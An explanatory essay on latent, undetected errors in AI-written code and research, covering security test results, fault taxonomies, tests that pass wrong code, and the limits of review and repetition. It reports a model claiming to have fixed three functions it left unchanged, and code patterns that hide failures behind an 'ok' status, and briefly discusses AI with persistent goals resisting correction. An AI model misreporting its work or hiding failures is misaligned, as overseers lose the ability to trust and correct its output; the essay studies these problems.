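# Latent and undetected errors in AI-produced code, science and analysis

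## What a latent error is and why it matters for catastrophic risk

AFNI is a software package that neuroscientists use to analyse brain scans. One of its programs calculates how large a patch of apparent brain activity must be before it is unlikely to be due to chance. For about fifteen years, the program looked for chance patches in too small an image, so it set the minimum size too low, and some patches of pure noise counted as findings. The program always ran to the end and gave numbers of about the size researchers expected, and nobody noticed the mistake. Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson found it while testing several packages on scans of people at rest, where any apparent response to a task had to be false. AFNI's maintainers corrected it in May 2015, and the three researchers described it in their 2016 paper *Cluster failure*.

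The wrong step in the program was a *fault*, a defect in a piece of work, whether or not it has done harm. Each analysis in which the program set the threshold too low was a *failure*, an event in which a fault produces a wrong result or behaviour in use. Until someone noticed it, the fault was also a *latent error*, an unnoticed fault in work people rely on. A latent error can cause failures while it remains unnoticed, as the one in AFNI did for years. This differs from what safety scientists call a latent condition, a weakness that does harm only once something triggers it.

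The number of latent errors that come to light depends on *detection capacity*, which is how many errors people and tools can find and confirm in a given time. This capacity is limited, and AI strains it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding agents, AI systems that write and change software on instruction, made programmers more productive. Only part of the gain reached the firms' output because code review became the bottleneck. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

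People made latent errors long before AI, but AI increases the amount of work produced, so even at a constant error rate there are more of them. AI also makes it less likely that anyone understood the work before others came to rely on it.

### Persistent goals and the claim that other AI is correctable

Most arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe, such as mass death or a permanent loss of human control, are not about mistakes. Many start from a system with a *persistent goal*, an aim it pursues across tasks and over time, which could give it a reason to resist correction. Nick Bostrom lays out this reasoning in *Superintelligence* (2014). A system is more likely to achieve almost any aim if it stays switched on and keeps that aim, so a capable system would have reason to hide what it was doing and stop people from changing it.

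A common reply is that the danger goes away if an AI system has no goal beyond its task and stops when the task is done. Such a system will make mistakes, some of them expensive or deadly, but it will not resist correction, and people will fix them. On this view, its failures have *correctability*, meaning that people can notice a failure, trace it to its cause, repair it and undo its effects in time.

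*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways for AI to go wrong. In one, AI systems come to seek influence for themselves. In the other, the only problem is that people cannot specify what they want. Christiano did not expect AI systems in this second case to kill anyone in the short term. Developers could probably train them to produce outcomes that look acceptable on video. He worried that when things had gone badly wrong, "those videos still look fine", and that the facts needed to recognize the trouble would be too complicated for people to grasp.

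Carl Shulman replied in the comments on the post that such a middle state would not last. He argued that people with fairly well aligned AI would immediately use it to build better aligned AI and would largely reverse earlier harms, such as Facebook's manipulation of users to maximise clicks. If they had already lost the power to reverse harms, they would go on to lose nearly all control. Christiano's median expectation was that people would avoid catastrophe, and he thought most routes to corrupted sensors would pass through stages with hints that a weaker AI could recognise.

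Shulman's point about reversal is good, and AI's growing usefulness as a repair tool supports it, but his example is a harm that people already knew about and debated publicly. People can't direct an AI system to reverse a harm that nobody knows about. They could direct it to search for unknown harms, but success would then depend on how good the search is. Christiano's argument from early hints does not apply well to ordinary mistakes, because deception that develops in stages may leave traces along the way, whereas the fault in AFNI was complete on the day someone wrote it.

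Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces anything an expert could not follow. Experts might leave work unread even though they could understand it.

A latent error can be catastrophic when it occurs in work that much else depends on, such as the software that runs infrastructure or the evidence that a powerful AI system is safe to use. A fault in brain-scan software could not cause a catastrophe, but an error in these areas can do irreversible damage before anyone learns of it, even if the AI system has no goal of its own.

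### Five steps of correction

To correct a failure, people must notice it, trace it to a cause, repair the fault, distribute the repair to everyone who relies on the faulty work, and undo the effects. Each step can go wrong. Suppose, for example, that a hospital group asks a coding agent for a routine that counts how many patients on a new drug develop liver damage. The routine runs once a month on that month's admissions and skips every record without a discharge date. Patients with liver damage tend to stay longer, so many of them have no discharge date when the routine runs, and it never checks their records again. It reports a rate of 1 in 500 when the true rate is 1 in 150.

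The fault may go unnoticed. An engineer tries the routine on last year's records and gets the right answer, because all of last year's patients have gone home. A rate of 1 in 500 is unremarkable for a drug, and there is no second count to compare it with. An automated reviewer might catch the fault, but such reviewers miss a lot. According to The Decoder, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, looked back at the bugs that had caused incidents on claude.ai and found that automated review by Claude would have stopped roughly a third of them before they reached users. People had already found those bugs because of the incidents, and it is unknown how well the reviewer would do on bugs that nobody ever found.

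Even if a liver specialist suspects that the rate is too low, she still has to find out why. Her patients may be older than average, a laboratory may have changed its test, or the low rate may be due to chance. The routine is one of thousands of changes that the hospital group's engineers approved that year, and the engineer who approved it remembers little about it. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee with a similar problem, who says that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

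Once someone has found the cause, the repair looks easy. The engineer asks the agent to include patients without a discharge date, and the agent does so in a minute. But the new version counts a patient twice if she moves between hospitals during her stay. The rate is now too high, though it still looks normal.

A good repair still has to be distributed. By this time other hospitals have copied the routine, some have asked their own agents to translate it into another programming language, and nobody has kept a list of the copies. AFNI had one official version with known maintainers, which made fixes easier to distribute, but the correction still helped only the laboratories that installed it.

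The effects of an error may be impossible to undo. Doctors have prescribed the drug for years because of the wrong rate, a treatment guideline cites it, and some patients have liver damage that correcting the rate will not heal. Sometimes people disagree about how large the effects are. AFNI's maintainers argued in 2017 that their critics had greatly overstated the effect of the old mistake on published results. In AI development, a flaw in research work can end up in a trained model. Bodkin and colleagues point out that such a flaw is expensive to remove, because the developer has to train the model again, and that it may not be detectable at all.

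The agent in this example finished its task in minutes, resisted nobody, and would have rewritten the routine for anyone who asked. Even so, noticing the error matters more than the other four steps, because until somebody notices, nobody has a reason to start them. If tracing or repair then fails, somebody already knows that the problem exists and can put more people on it.

### Errors whose output looks normal

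Most mistakes are less troublesome than that. The hospital's routine might have crashed on the first record without a discharge date, and the engineer would have known within the hour. Or it might have reported that 140 percent of patients had liver damage. Someone would have to read that result to catch the error, but most people who read it would send it back. The subject here is errors that let the work run to completion and leave the output looking normal.

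Whether a result looks normal depends on who checks it, so the same error can be visible to one person and latent to another. A specialist who has treated many patients on similar drugs might find a rate of 1 in 500 suspiciously low where an administrator sees nothing odd. More errors look normal when the people checking know less about the subject or have less time.

AI coding tools now produce almost no code that fails to compile (that is, code the computer rejects as an invalid program), but they have made much less progress on errors that leave the output looking normal. Veracode, a company that sells software security testing, tested more than 100 models over a year. *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 100 percent of the models' code compiled, but nearly 44 percent contained a weakness from a standard list of serious security risks. A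 program with such a weakness usually works normally until an attacker exploits it. The average pass rate on security had risen only from 55 to 56 percent. The models had no instruction to attend to security, so a careful user might get better results.

Correction by AI also works best where errors are easy to see. The Decoder reports that Claude delivered more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. This is evidence that people with capable AI can repair things quickly, but in this case they knew which errors they wanted to remove and could count them before and after.

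### How much code and research AI now produces

The best broad measure of AI's share of programming comes from GitHub, a platform where programmers store code and propose changes to it. A proposed change is called a pull request, and someone normally reviews it before it becomes part of the project. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) takes its figures from GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026). In September 2026, more than 40 percent of pull requests began with an agent's draft, up from 17 percent in March. Agents opened 110 million pull requests that month, about six times as many as in March. These figures count pull requests, not lines of code, and include only the agents GitHub can detect, so the true share is probably higher. About 87 percent of agents' pull requests change several files at once, compared with 79 percent of the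 others, which gives reviewers more to check.

Surveys give similar estimates of AI's share of code, though each measures something slightly different. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) takes its 47 percent figure from a 2026 survey of developers by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, asked 1,149 technology professionals about 2025, and their estimates averaged 42 percent for code that AI had written or significantly assisted. Nobody has measured the industry-wide share, as EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* notes. Close to 50 percent is a reasonable guess for the second half of 2026.

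The share is higher at the companies that build AI. Google says AI wrote 25 percent of its new code in October 2024, 50 percent in the fall of 2025 and 75 percent by April 2026, with human developers reviewing the result (The Decoder, *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*). Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that enters Anthropic's codebase, and that engineers there ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. The review article *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 accepted pull requests a week with no human-written code.

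Figures for research are scarcer, and the most precise ones describe a single company. Claude "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). The figure is one of a set of metrics the company proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also cover the oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general request while a person supervises, corrects the course and approves the output. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work. Bodkin and colleagues observe that a person can supervise in this sense without understanding the output, and that none of the published metrics measures whether staff understand it.

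Companies tend to accompany their figures with the assurance that engineers approve the code, but approval can mean a close reading or a glance. Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of how closely reviewers read the public code of 224 organisations that develop AI. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36 percent as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had written on changes in early 2024, before coding agents were in use. For changes with no detected AI involvement, the figure was 46 percent. Chen and Stratton found that reviews of code updates involved more comments once firms adopted agents. Both findings can be true because programmers now submit far more code, so a reviewer can write more comments per review but fewer per line. Comments are only a rough sign of attention, since a reviewer can read carefully and have nothing to add.

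## How AI coding tools introduce faults and vulnerabilities

A coding model writes a program by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next, based on the request and the code it has been given. It learned what is likely from existing code, much of it from public sites such as GitHub. The resulting program usually works, but it contains a fault when the likely code differs from the correct code. People tend to miss the fault if both versions would behave the same in ordinary use.

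### Unsafe patterns and missing requirements

Suppose a programmer asks an AI coding tool for a function that finds a customer in a database by name. The function has to build a query in SQL, a language for retrieving and changing data in databases. It can paste whatever the user typed into the text of the query, or it can send the name separately so that the database treats it only as a name. Both versions work for an ordinary name like Maria Jensen. But in the first version, a visitor who types SQL instead of a name can make the database run it, and so read or delete other people's records. Programmers call this SQL injection, and it is a *vulnerability*, a software fault that an attacker can use to make a system do what it should not.

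Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) attributes insecure AI-generated code partly to training data. Public code, especially in older projects, contains thousands of SQL queries built by pasting text together, and models learn common patterns whether or not they are safe. Veracode suspects that old code also explains why models do much worse in Java than in other languages. Even so, models now avoid SQL injection in more than 80 percent of Veracode's tasks, probably because safe queries are also common in public code and differ from unsafe ones by only a line or two.

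Other vulnerabilities are spread across a program. Many programs keep a log, a record of events that staff consult when something goes wrong. If a program copies the contents of a web form into its log unaltered, someone can add a false entry by typing a line break followed by a made-up event. The line of code that writes to the log looks the same whether the text is dangerous or harmless. To tell the difference, a model would have to trace the text back to where it entered the program, perhaps through several files.

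AI coding tools often lack information that the code doesn't contain. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) collected faults that developers had blamed on AI tools and identified the cause where possible. The most common cause, with 43 cases, was a request that left out a requirement. In one project, GitHub's Copilot sorted the options in a poll alphabetically, and the developer who undid the change wrote that there had been no reason for it. The developer knew that the options had an order, but people rarely think to write down such things. An alphabetical list also looks tidy, so a reviewer has little reason to question it.

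A model can drop a requirement it met earlier. One developer asked ChatGPT to include a particular method in a program, and it did. When the developer then asked for the program to cover more types of data, the new version covered them but left out the method. Tufano and colleagues attributed 28 faults to models losing track of long conversations and another 24 to models ignoring instructions.

Models also use functions and other interfaces that do not exist. Tufano and colleagues attributed 27 faults to this. Such faults rarely stay hidden for long, because the code usually fails to compile or fails when first run.

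AI models sometimes invent the names of packages, and attackers can exploit this. A package is ready-made code that programmers install by name from a public registry, and anyone can publish one on the largest registries. If a model tells a programmer to install a package that does not exist, the installation fails and the programmer finds out. But if an attacker notices that models keep inventing the same name and publishes a harmful package under it, the installation succeeds and no error message exposes the mistake. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2024) examined 576,000 code samples written by 16 models. At least 5.2 percent of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7 percent for openly available models. Those models are now old, and current ones may do much better.

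### Code that hides its own failures

When a program cannot complete a step, it normally raises an exception, a signal that stops the program unless some other part of the code catches it. Programmers catch exceptions for good reasons, for example to try again after a lost connection. They can also catch an exception and do nothing useful with it, which is known as swallowing it. The following function, which stores temperature readings from a refrigerator full of vaccines, does this:

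```python
def save_reading(reading):
    try:
        database.insert(reading)
    except Exception:
        log.warning("reading not saved")
    return {"status": "ok"}
```

Normally, the third line stores the reading and the last line returns "ok". One midnight, the database runs out of disk space, and the third line raises an exception. The fourth line catches every kind of exception, so the program keeps running. It writes a warning to a log that perhaps nobody reads and still returns "ok". On receiving this, the device that sent the reading deletes its own copy. The readings resume at six in the morning, when a technician frees some space, but the chart joins midnight to six o'clock with a straight line that looks like a steady temperature.

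The fix is to let the exception through, or to return "ok" only after the database has stored the reading. Both the faulty and the fixed version pass a test that uses a working database.

A default value can have the same effect. For example, a function that counts the night's unanswered alarms might return zero when it cannot reach the alarm server. Zero is also the correct count when no alarms went unanswered, so a reader cannot tell from the result whether the connection failed.

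Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, gives a similar example and proposes a reason why AI tools might write such code. During training, people or automatic tests score a model's programs. A program that crashes gets a bad score, while one that runs to the end and returns something slightly wrong may get a good one. Over many rounds, this could favour code that keeps running even after an error. Parris calls this a hypothesis and suggests testing it directly by comparing models before and after training on human feedback. A simpler explanation is that models may have learned the habit from their training data, since people also write code that swallows exceptions.

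### How often models write vulnerable code in tests

Researchers have measured vulnerabilities more thoroughly than most other faults in AI-written code. In 2022, Pearce and colleagues found that about 40 percent of the code Copilot produced in their study was vulnerable. Copilot later gained a filter against some kinds of vulnerable code, but newer work found that it still often produced insecure code (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code*, 2025).

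Veracode has run a similar test repeatedly since 2025. It gives each model 80 tasks, five for every combination of four programming languages and four weaknesses. In each task, the model completes a function, which can be written safely or unsafely, from a comment describing what it should do. Veracode then scans the answer with its own software. Vonk (2026) reports in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* that the average pass rate stayed at 55 to 56 percent until July 2026 and reached 62 percent in October. The table gives the pass rates in percent, from Veracode for the spring and from Vonk for July and October. The last row is the plain average of the four weaknesses.

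| Weakness | What an attacker can do | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | Break an outdated method of protecting data | 86 | 87 | 87 |
| SQL injection | Run commands in the database | 82 | 83 | 84 |
| Cross-site scripting | Run code in another visitor's browser | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Log injection | Forge entries in the log | 13 | 12 | 13 |
| Average of the four | | 49 | 49 | 50 |

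Veracode's headline figure rose by six points between July and October, while the average of the four weaknesses has barely moved. Vonk noticed that the October figures are inconsistent and found no explanation from Veracode. The headline figure and the four-weakness average should agree if they cover the same models and each weakness still has the same number of tasks. They did not agree in the spring or in July either, but the gap has grown from about 6 points to about 12.

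Part of the rise in the headline may come from a change in the models tested. Vonk checked that 62 percent is the average of the 18 models in the October ranking. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), published in July, describes 56 percent as the average across more than 100 models tested over four years. If both descriptions are accurate, the comparison is between new models and a pool that includes old ones.

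The best scores have improved little. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared first place in October with 73 percent. Veracode (2026) called this a record and gave the previous high as 68 percent, but Veracode (2025) had reported 72 percent for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier. The lowest-ranked models in October scored between 44 and 50 percent. The only notable gain was in cross-site scripting, where the safe solution is usually a standard function that modern web frameworks apply by default. Log injection has no such function, and its pass rate has stayed at about 12 percent since the tests began.

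Veracode sells code scanning, so it gains if customers distrust AI-written code. It also chose tasks that invite an insecure solution, while most code that programmers need has no place where these four weaknesses could occur. A failure rate of 38 percent therefore does not mean that 38 percent of AI-written code is vulnerable. The test format may also partly explain the low score for log injection. A model that completes a single function is not shown where the text comes from, though a careful programmer in that position would clean it anyway. A scanner may also flag code that would be harmless in a program that had already cleaned the text.

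In another respect the test is too lenient, because it covers only four weaknesses that a scanner can recognise. Vonk searched his own website, which he had built with the coding agent Claude Code, for the patterns in Veracode's test. In one place the site inserted search results into a page without first making the text safe. According to a comment in the code, the search library had already done this. That may well be true, but someone else maintains the library and could change it. Vonk points out that none of Veracode's tests would catch such an assumption.

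A separate test that also required the code to work produced lower scores. Ilya Kabanov gave four models 200 tasks from two established benchmarks, each built around a particular security flaw. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the models wrote working code for 83 to 95 percent of the tasks, compared with 44 to 61 percent for an earlier generation. Only 24 to 36 percent of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw. Checkmarx, another security company, paid for the study but said it had not designed the tests or influenced the conclusions. The four models, which included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, are older than the leaders in Veracode's October test. Even so, the share of working code has risen sharply, and Veracode's scores give little sign of a similar rise in security.

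### Vulnerabilities that reached users

Since May 2025, a laboratory at Georgia Tech has tried to count the vulnerabilities that AI coding tools introduce into software people use. Tests that give models tasks containing a trap don't measure this. The laboratory's project, the Vibe Security Radar, is named after "vibe coding", the practice of building software by instructing an AI tool and largely trusting what it writes. The team starts from public catalogues of known vulnerabilities, including the main one, whose entries are called CVEs. For each vulnerability, it finds the commit (a saved set of changes to a software project) that repaired the fault, then works backwards to the commit that introduced it. If that earlier commit carries an AI tool's signature, such as a co-author tag or a bot's email address, the team flags it. AI agents then go through the software project's history to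 judge whether AI-written code contributed to the vulnerability.

By March 2026 the team had confirmed 74 cases, including 6 in January, 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, thinks the true number across open-source software is five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700.

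His main reason is that the method depends on signatures. Claude Code accounts for more of the confirmed cases than any other tool, mostly because it always signs its work, whereas Copilot's suggestions as a programmer types leave no trace. Some developers also remove the signatures. OpenClaw, a project that relies heavily on AI-written code, has more than 300 published security advisories, but Zhao's team could confirm AI involvement in only about 20. Many other vulnerabilities never get a public identifier.

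Zhao's estimate is an informed guess, because nobody knows how many of the unsigned commits came from AI. The team could also attribute human errors to AI, because a signature shows only that a tool took part in a commit. The team relies on AI agents to judge whether the tool wrote the faulty part.

The rise from 6 to 35 vulnerabilities in two months does not show that AI code became more dangerous. Zhao says that Claude Code alone accounted for more than 4 percent of public GitHub commits in February and that its share was growing, so the number of vulnerabilities would have risen even at a constant rate per line. Vulnerabilities are also published some time after the code is written, and the delay varies. The radar starts from vulnerabilities that someone has found, reported and repaired, so it leaves out latent errors.

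### A taxonomy of faults in real projects

Many faults in AI-written code are unrelated to security, and Tufano and colleagues compiled the broadest catalogue of them. They searched the public history of GitHub from January 2022 to October 2025 for commit messages in which developers blamed an AI tool for a fault, such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot". They read the 914 candidates and confirmed 230. They also read 299 conversations in which ChatGPT had apologised to a developer, and found 453 exchanges about a real mistake in its code. They then interviewed 20 people who use AI coding tools.

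They identified 87 types of fault in this material and sorted them into eight groups. The largest group, with 39 percent of the cases, is code that runs but does the wrong thing. Another 25 percent is code that will not build, and 12 percent is code that works but is hard to read or maintain, often because the model duplicated code already in the project. The remaining groups cover user interfaces, configuration, testing, performance and documentation.

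The first group contains most of the faults that could stay latent. In 44 cases the code failed to handle an unusual input, such as an empty list or a missing value. In 36 cases the model called an existing function that didn't do what the task needed, and in 32 it called the right function with the wrong settings. One developer corrected a call from `selectRelevantChunks()` to `selectChunks()` and blamed both Copilot and "my poor review skills".

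Comparing the conversations with the commits gives a rough idea of which faults get past the developer. Tufano and colleagues found 54 cases of a fundamentally wrong method in the conversations and only 7 in the commits. They think developers rarely save code whose overall logic is visibly wrong. Some smaller faults were more common in the commits. Wrong conditions (code that takes the wrong branch), poor error handling and arithmetic mistakes appear 30 times in the commits and 6 times in the conversations. Developers seem to catch the obvious mistakes while they are still talking to the model, and the less obvious ones get into the project. The numbers are small, though, and the conversations come only from ChatGPT, while the search of commits covered 17 tools.

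Interviews and a survey also suggest that the less obvious faults are the troublesome ones. Of the 20 people interviewed, 19 said that AI tools produce subtle bugs that are hard to spot by reading the code. Gao and colleagues describe a survey in which 34 practitioners and researchers found syntax errors the easiest to fix, but found misunderstandings of the request, unconfirmed assumptions and forgotten edge cases hard to diagnose.

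The taxonomy is a better guide to the kinds of fault than to how common they are now. Almost all of the code in Veracode's July test compiled, so failures to build probably make up much less than 25 percent of faults today. The taxonomy also includes only faults that someone noticed and blamed on AI, in writing or in an interview, so it leaves out those that developers fixed without comment or never saw.

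### Comparisons with human programmers

Veracode tested only models, so its high failure rates do not show whether AI does worse than people on the same tasks. The 20 people Tufano and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how AI faults compare with human ones. Eight thought that many AI faults resemble human ones, and three compared them to the mistakes of junior developers. Almost all of the interviewees had also met faults that seemed specific to AI.

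Early experiments compared people who had an AI assistant with people who did not. At Stanford in 2023, Perry and colleagues found that those with an assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure, according to The AI Downside's *How Secure Is the Code Your AI Writes?* (2026). People who think their code is safe have less reason to check it. In *Lost at C*, published the same year as the Stanford study, Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues asked 58 students to write a shopping-list program in C, some with suggestions from a model. Those with suggestions made serious security errors at a rate at most 10 percent higher than the others, which the researchers considered a small effect. The effect of an assistant can depend heavily on the task and the people. Both experiments used models far weaker than today's, and a person still wrote much of the program, so they provide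 little evidence about agents that write whole changes by themselves.

More recently, Parris compared 955 files that coding agents had written or changed with 955 files from GitHub that showed no sign of AI involvement, matched by programming language and size. The people and AI were not doing the same tasks. His scanner looks for code that conceals failure, as the refrigerator function does. It found 0.435 serious cases per file in the AI group and 0.242 in the human group, or 1.8 times as many, and the AI group had the higher rate in each of Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. An earlier round with 300 files in each group had found a smaller difference overall and none in Python.

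Most of the excess was in exception handling, where 263 checks failed in the AI group and 185 in the human group. The groups were about equal on several other checks. For example, the check for functions that return an empty value that could mean either "no result" or "an error occurred" failed 30 times in the AI group and 32 times in the human group. The human files did worse on background tasks whose completion is never checked, with 96 failures against 80 for the AI files.

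These mixed results make the study more believable, since a scanner biased against AI code would have found more of every problem in it. But Parris wrote the scanner to look for the pattern he expected, and he acknowledges that some of what it flags is deliberate and harmless. The two groups of files may also come from different kinds of software. A program that calls many outside services has more exceptions to catch, and so more chances to swallow one, whether a person or an AI writes it. His numbers are reasonable evidence that AI-written code swallows exceptions more often than human code does. The evidence that AI writes worse code in general is much weaker. Settling that question would require comparing current agents with experienced programmers on the same tasks.

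## How faulty work passes tests and review

Most new code goes through two checks before people rely on it. Automatic tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Then a person or another AI system reviews the change and approves it or sends it back. A swallowed exception or a forgotten edge case becomes a latent error when both checks miss it.

### What a passed test shows

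A test covers only the inputs someone chose to try. A function that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible pairs of inputs, and a computer that tried a billion pairs per second would need almost 600 years to try them all. Only a formal proof covers every input, so programmers test a sample. If a function goes wrong on one input in 10,000, then 100 randomly chosen tests have a 1 percent chance of hitting a bad input, and 1,000 tests have a chance of about 10 percent. Good programmers are more likely to find such errors because they deliberately test unusual inputs, such as an empty list, but they have to think of those inputs first.

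The expected results can also be wrong, especially if the same model writes both the code and its tests. Suppose the agent that wrote the hospital's liver-damage routine also tests it. The agent assumed that every patient has a discharge date, so it invents ten patients who all have one. The routine counts them correctly, and the tests pass because none of them includes a patient without a discharge date.

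*Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence of how much faulty code passes the tests of real projects. The researchers took 212 past changes to eight open-source projects, including the video software FFmpeg, and asked three models to make each change again from its original description. Most were bug fixes of about four lines. They ran each project's tests on the models' versions. Two doctoral students then checked every version by hand, using inputs that had triggered the original bug.

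The models were GPT-4o, whose training data ends in May 2024 according to the researchers, and two small models, Qwen3-Coder from July 2025 and Ministral3 from December 2025. All three are far behind current models, and each had only one attempt at every change. The table covers the seven projects that have tests. The figures in its last column are minimums, because some correct versions may not have passed.

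| Model | Passed the tests | Correct on inspection | Passed but wrong, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 124 | 60 | 64 |
| Ministral3 | 84 | 30 | 54 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 77 | 43 | 34 |

At least half of the versions GPT-4o wrote that passed the tests were wrong. In FFmpeg, it got only 10 of the project's 75 changes right, but all 56 of its versions that the researchers could test passed.

Faulty code passes tests mainly because developers often fix a bug without adding a test for it. The project's tests passed before the fix and pass after it, so they also pass if a model changes nothing. GPT-4o returned the code unchanged in 15 cases. In one of them, a data structure could crash the program, and GPT-4o said it had fixed all three affected functions but had changed none of them. A tool that scans code for suspicious patterns was no better at detecting missing changes. It raised 53 warnings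 about Qwen3-Coder's code and 61 about the human code, even though Qwen3-Coder had left 44 changes empty or incomplete.

Current models would get many more of these changes right, but the human-written tests would still let a wrong version through, whether a person or a model produced it.

Tests can also reject correct work. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives models real problems from GitHub and grades their solutions with tests. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Models had also seen some of the problems during training, so a high score could come partly from memory. Memory does not always help, though. In 5 of the 16 cases Chong and colleagues found in which GPT-4o cited a source for its code, the source was an old copy that still contained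 the bug.

### Which errors survive a check

Suppose a batch of work contains 100 errors, 80 obvious and 20 subtle. A reviewer catches 95 percent of the obvious errors and 20 percent of the subtle ones, leaving 4 obvious and 16 subtle errors. The review has removed 80 percent of the errors, but the subtle share has risen from one fifth to four fifths. The catch rates are invented, but any check that works better on obvious errors raises the proportion of subtle ones among those that remain.

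Now suppose that a better model makes only 10 obvious errors but still makes 20 subtle ones. The reviewer finds about 14 errors instead of 80, while the number missed falls only from 20 to between 16 and 17. Anyone who judges the model by the errors reviewers find will think it is about six times better, but its users will encounter almost as many failures as before.

Training a model on reviewers' approval has a similar effect. In a simplified example, 80 of 1,000 pieces of work contain an obvious error and 20 contain a subtle one. Reviewers with the same catch rates approve what looks right to them, and the developer trains the model to imitate only the approved work. After three rounds, obvious errors have almost disappeared, but about 11 pieces in 1,000 still contain a subtle error. Real training is more complicated, and the results could be worse if it also rewards hiding faults, as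 Parris suspects it does with swallowed exceptions.

### Random and systematic error

Having the model repeat the work and comparing the results exposes random errors, which differ from one run to the next, but not a *systematic error*, which recurs in the same direction. If ten agents write the hospital's routine and nine report a rate of 1 in 150 while one reports 1 in 500, someone will investigate the one that differs. But if all ten skip patients without a discharge date, they will all report 1 in 500, and the wrong rate will look well confirmed.

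Statisticians describe the difference with a formula:

Error = Bias² + Variance

The error here is the average squared distance from the right answer. Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. If the right answer is 10 and four runs give 12, 13, 13 and 14, the average is 13, so the bias is 3. The variance is 0.5, and adding it to the squared bias of 9 gives an error of 9.5. Averaging the four runs removes the scatter but still gives 13.

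Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this formula to study how AI systems fail. A system that consistently pursued the wrong goal would produce mostly bias, while one that failed differently each time, a "hot mess", would produce mostly variance. The researchers called the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". In the example above, it is 0.5 out of 9.5, or about 5 percent.

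The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, programming problems from GitHub, and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the programming problems, they recorded which tests each attempt passed. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities.

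Variance made up a larger share of the models' errors when they reasoned longer or took more actions. This held when comparing long and short attempts at the same question. The effect of model size was less clear. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest questions, though the second trend was noisy. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers in groups of up to 32, variance fell in proportion to group size and bias did not change.

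Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing goals nobody trained it to pursue. Their example is an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. If they are right, failures that don't come from a persistent goal deserve more attention than they usually get.

RobertM (2026) objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent, while a superb model counts as incoherent if its few errors are random. RobertM also argued that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments, and that none of the results supported conclusions about superintelligent AI. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers,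 replied in the comments that incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of the three settings in the paper's main comparison, and that the link with task length was extremely robust. He apologised for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post, and the team revised it. The revised post describes the relationship between incoherence and intelligence as inconsistent.

Even the result about length has a rival explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers seem plausible than a short one can. The scatter would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models.

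The dispute is mostly about what very capable AI would do, which experiments on models from 2025 cannot settle. The averaging result matters more for latent errors, and it follows from the formula whatever one thinks of the word "incoherence". Much like review, repetition filters out random errors but leaves systematic ones. Hägele and colleagues could measure bias only because they already knew the right answers. When nobody knows the right answer, agreement among thirty answers doesn't show whether they are correct.

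### Human reviewers

*Automation bias* is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. It grows when the machine performs well. A reviewer who finds a mistake in every second change keeps reading carefully, but after forty good changes in a row, careful reading starts to feel like a waste of time and the reviewer only glances at the next one. The better model in the earlier calculation would have this effect, because the reviewer finds a sixth as many errors while nearly as many get through as with the weaker model. Perry and colleagues found misplaced confidence in people who had an AI assistant, which is consistent with this.

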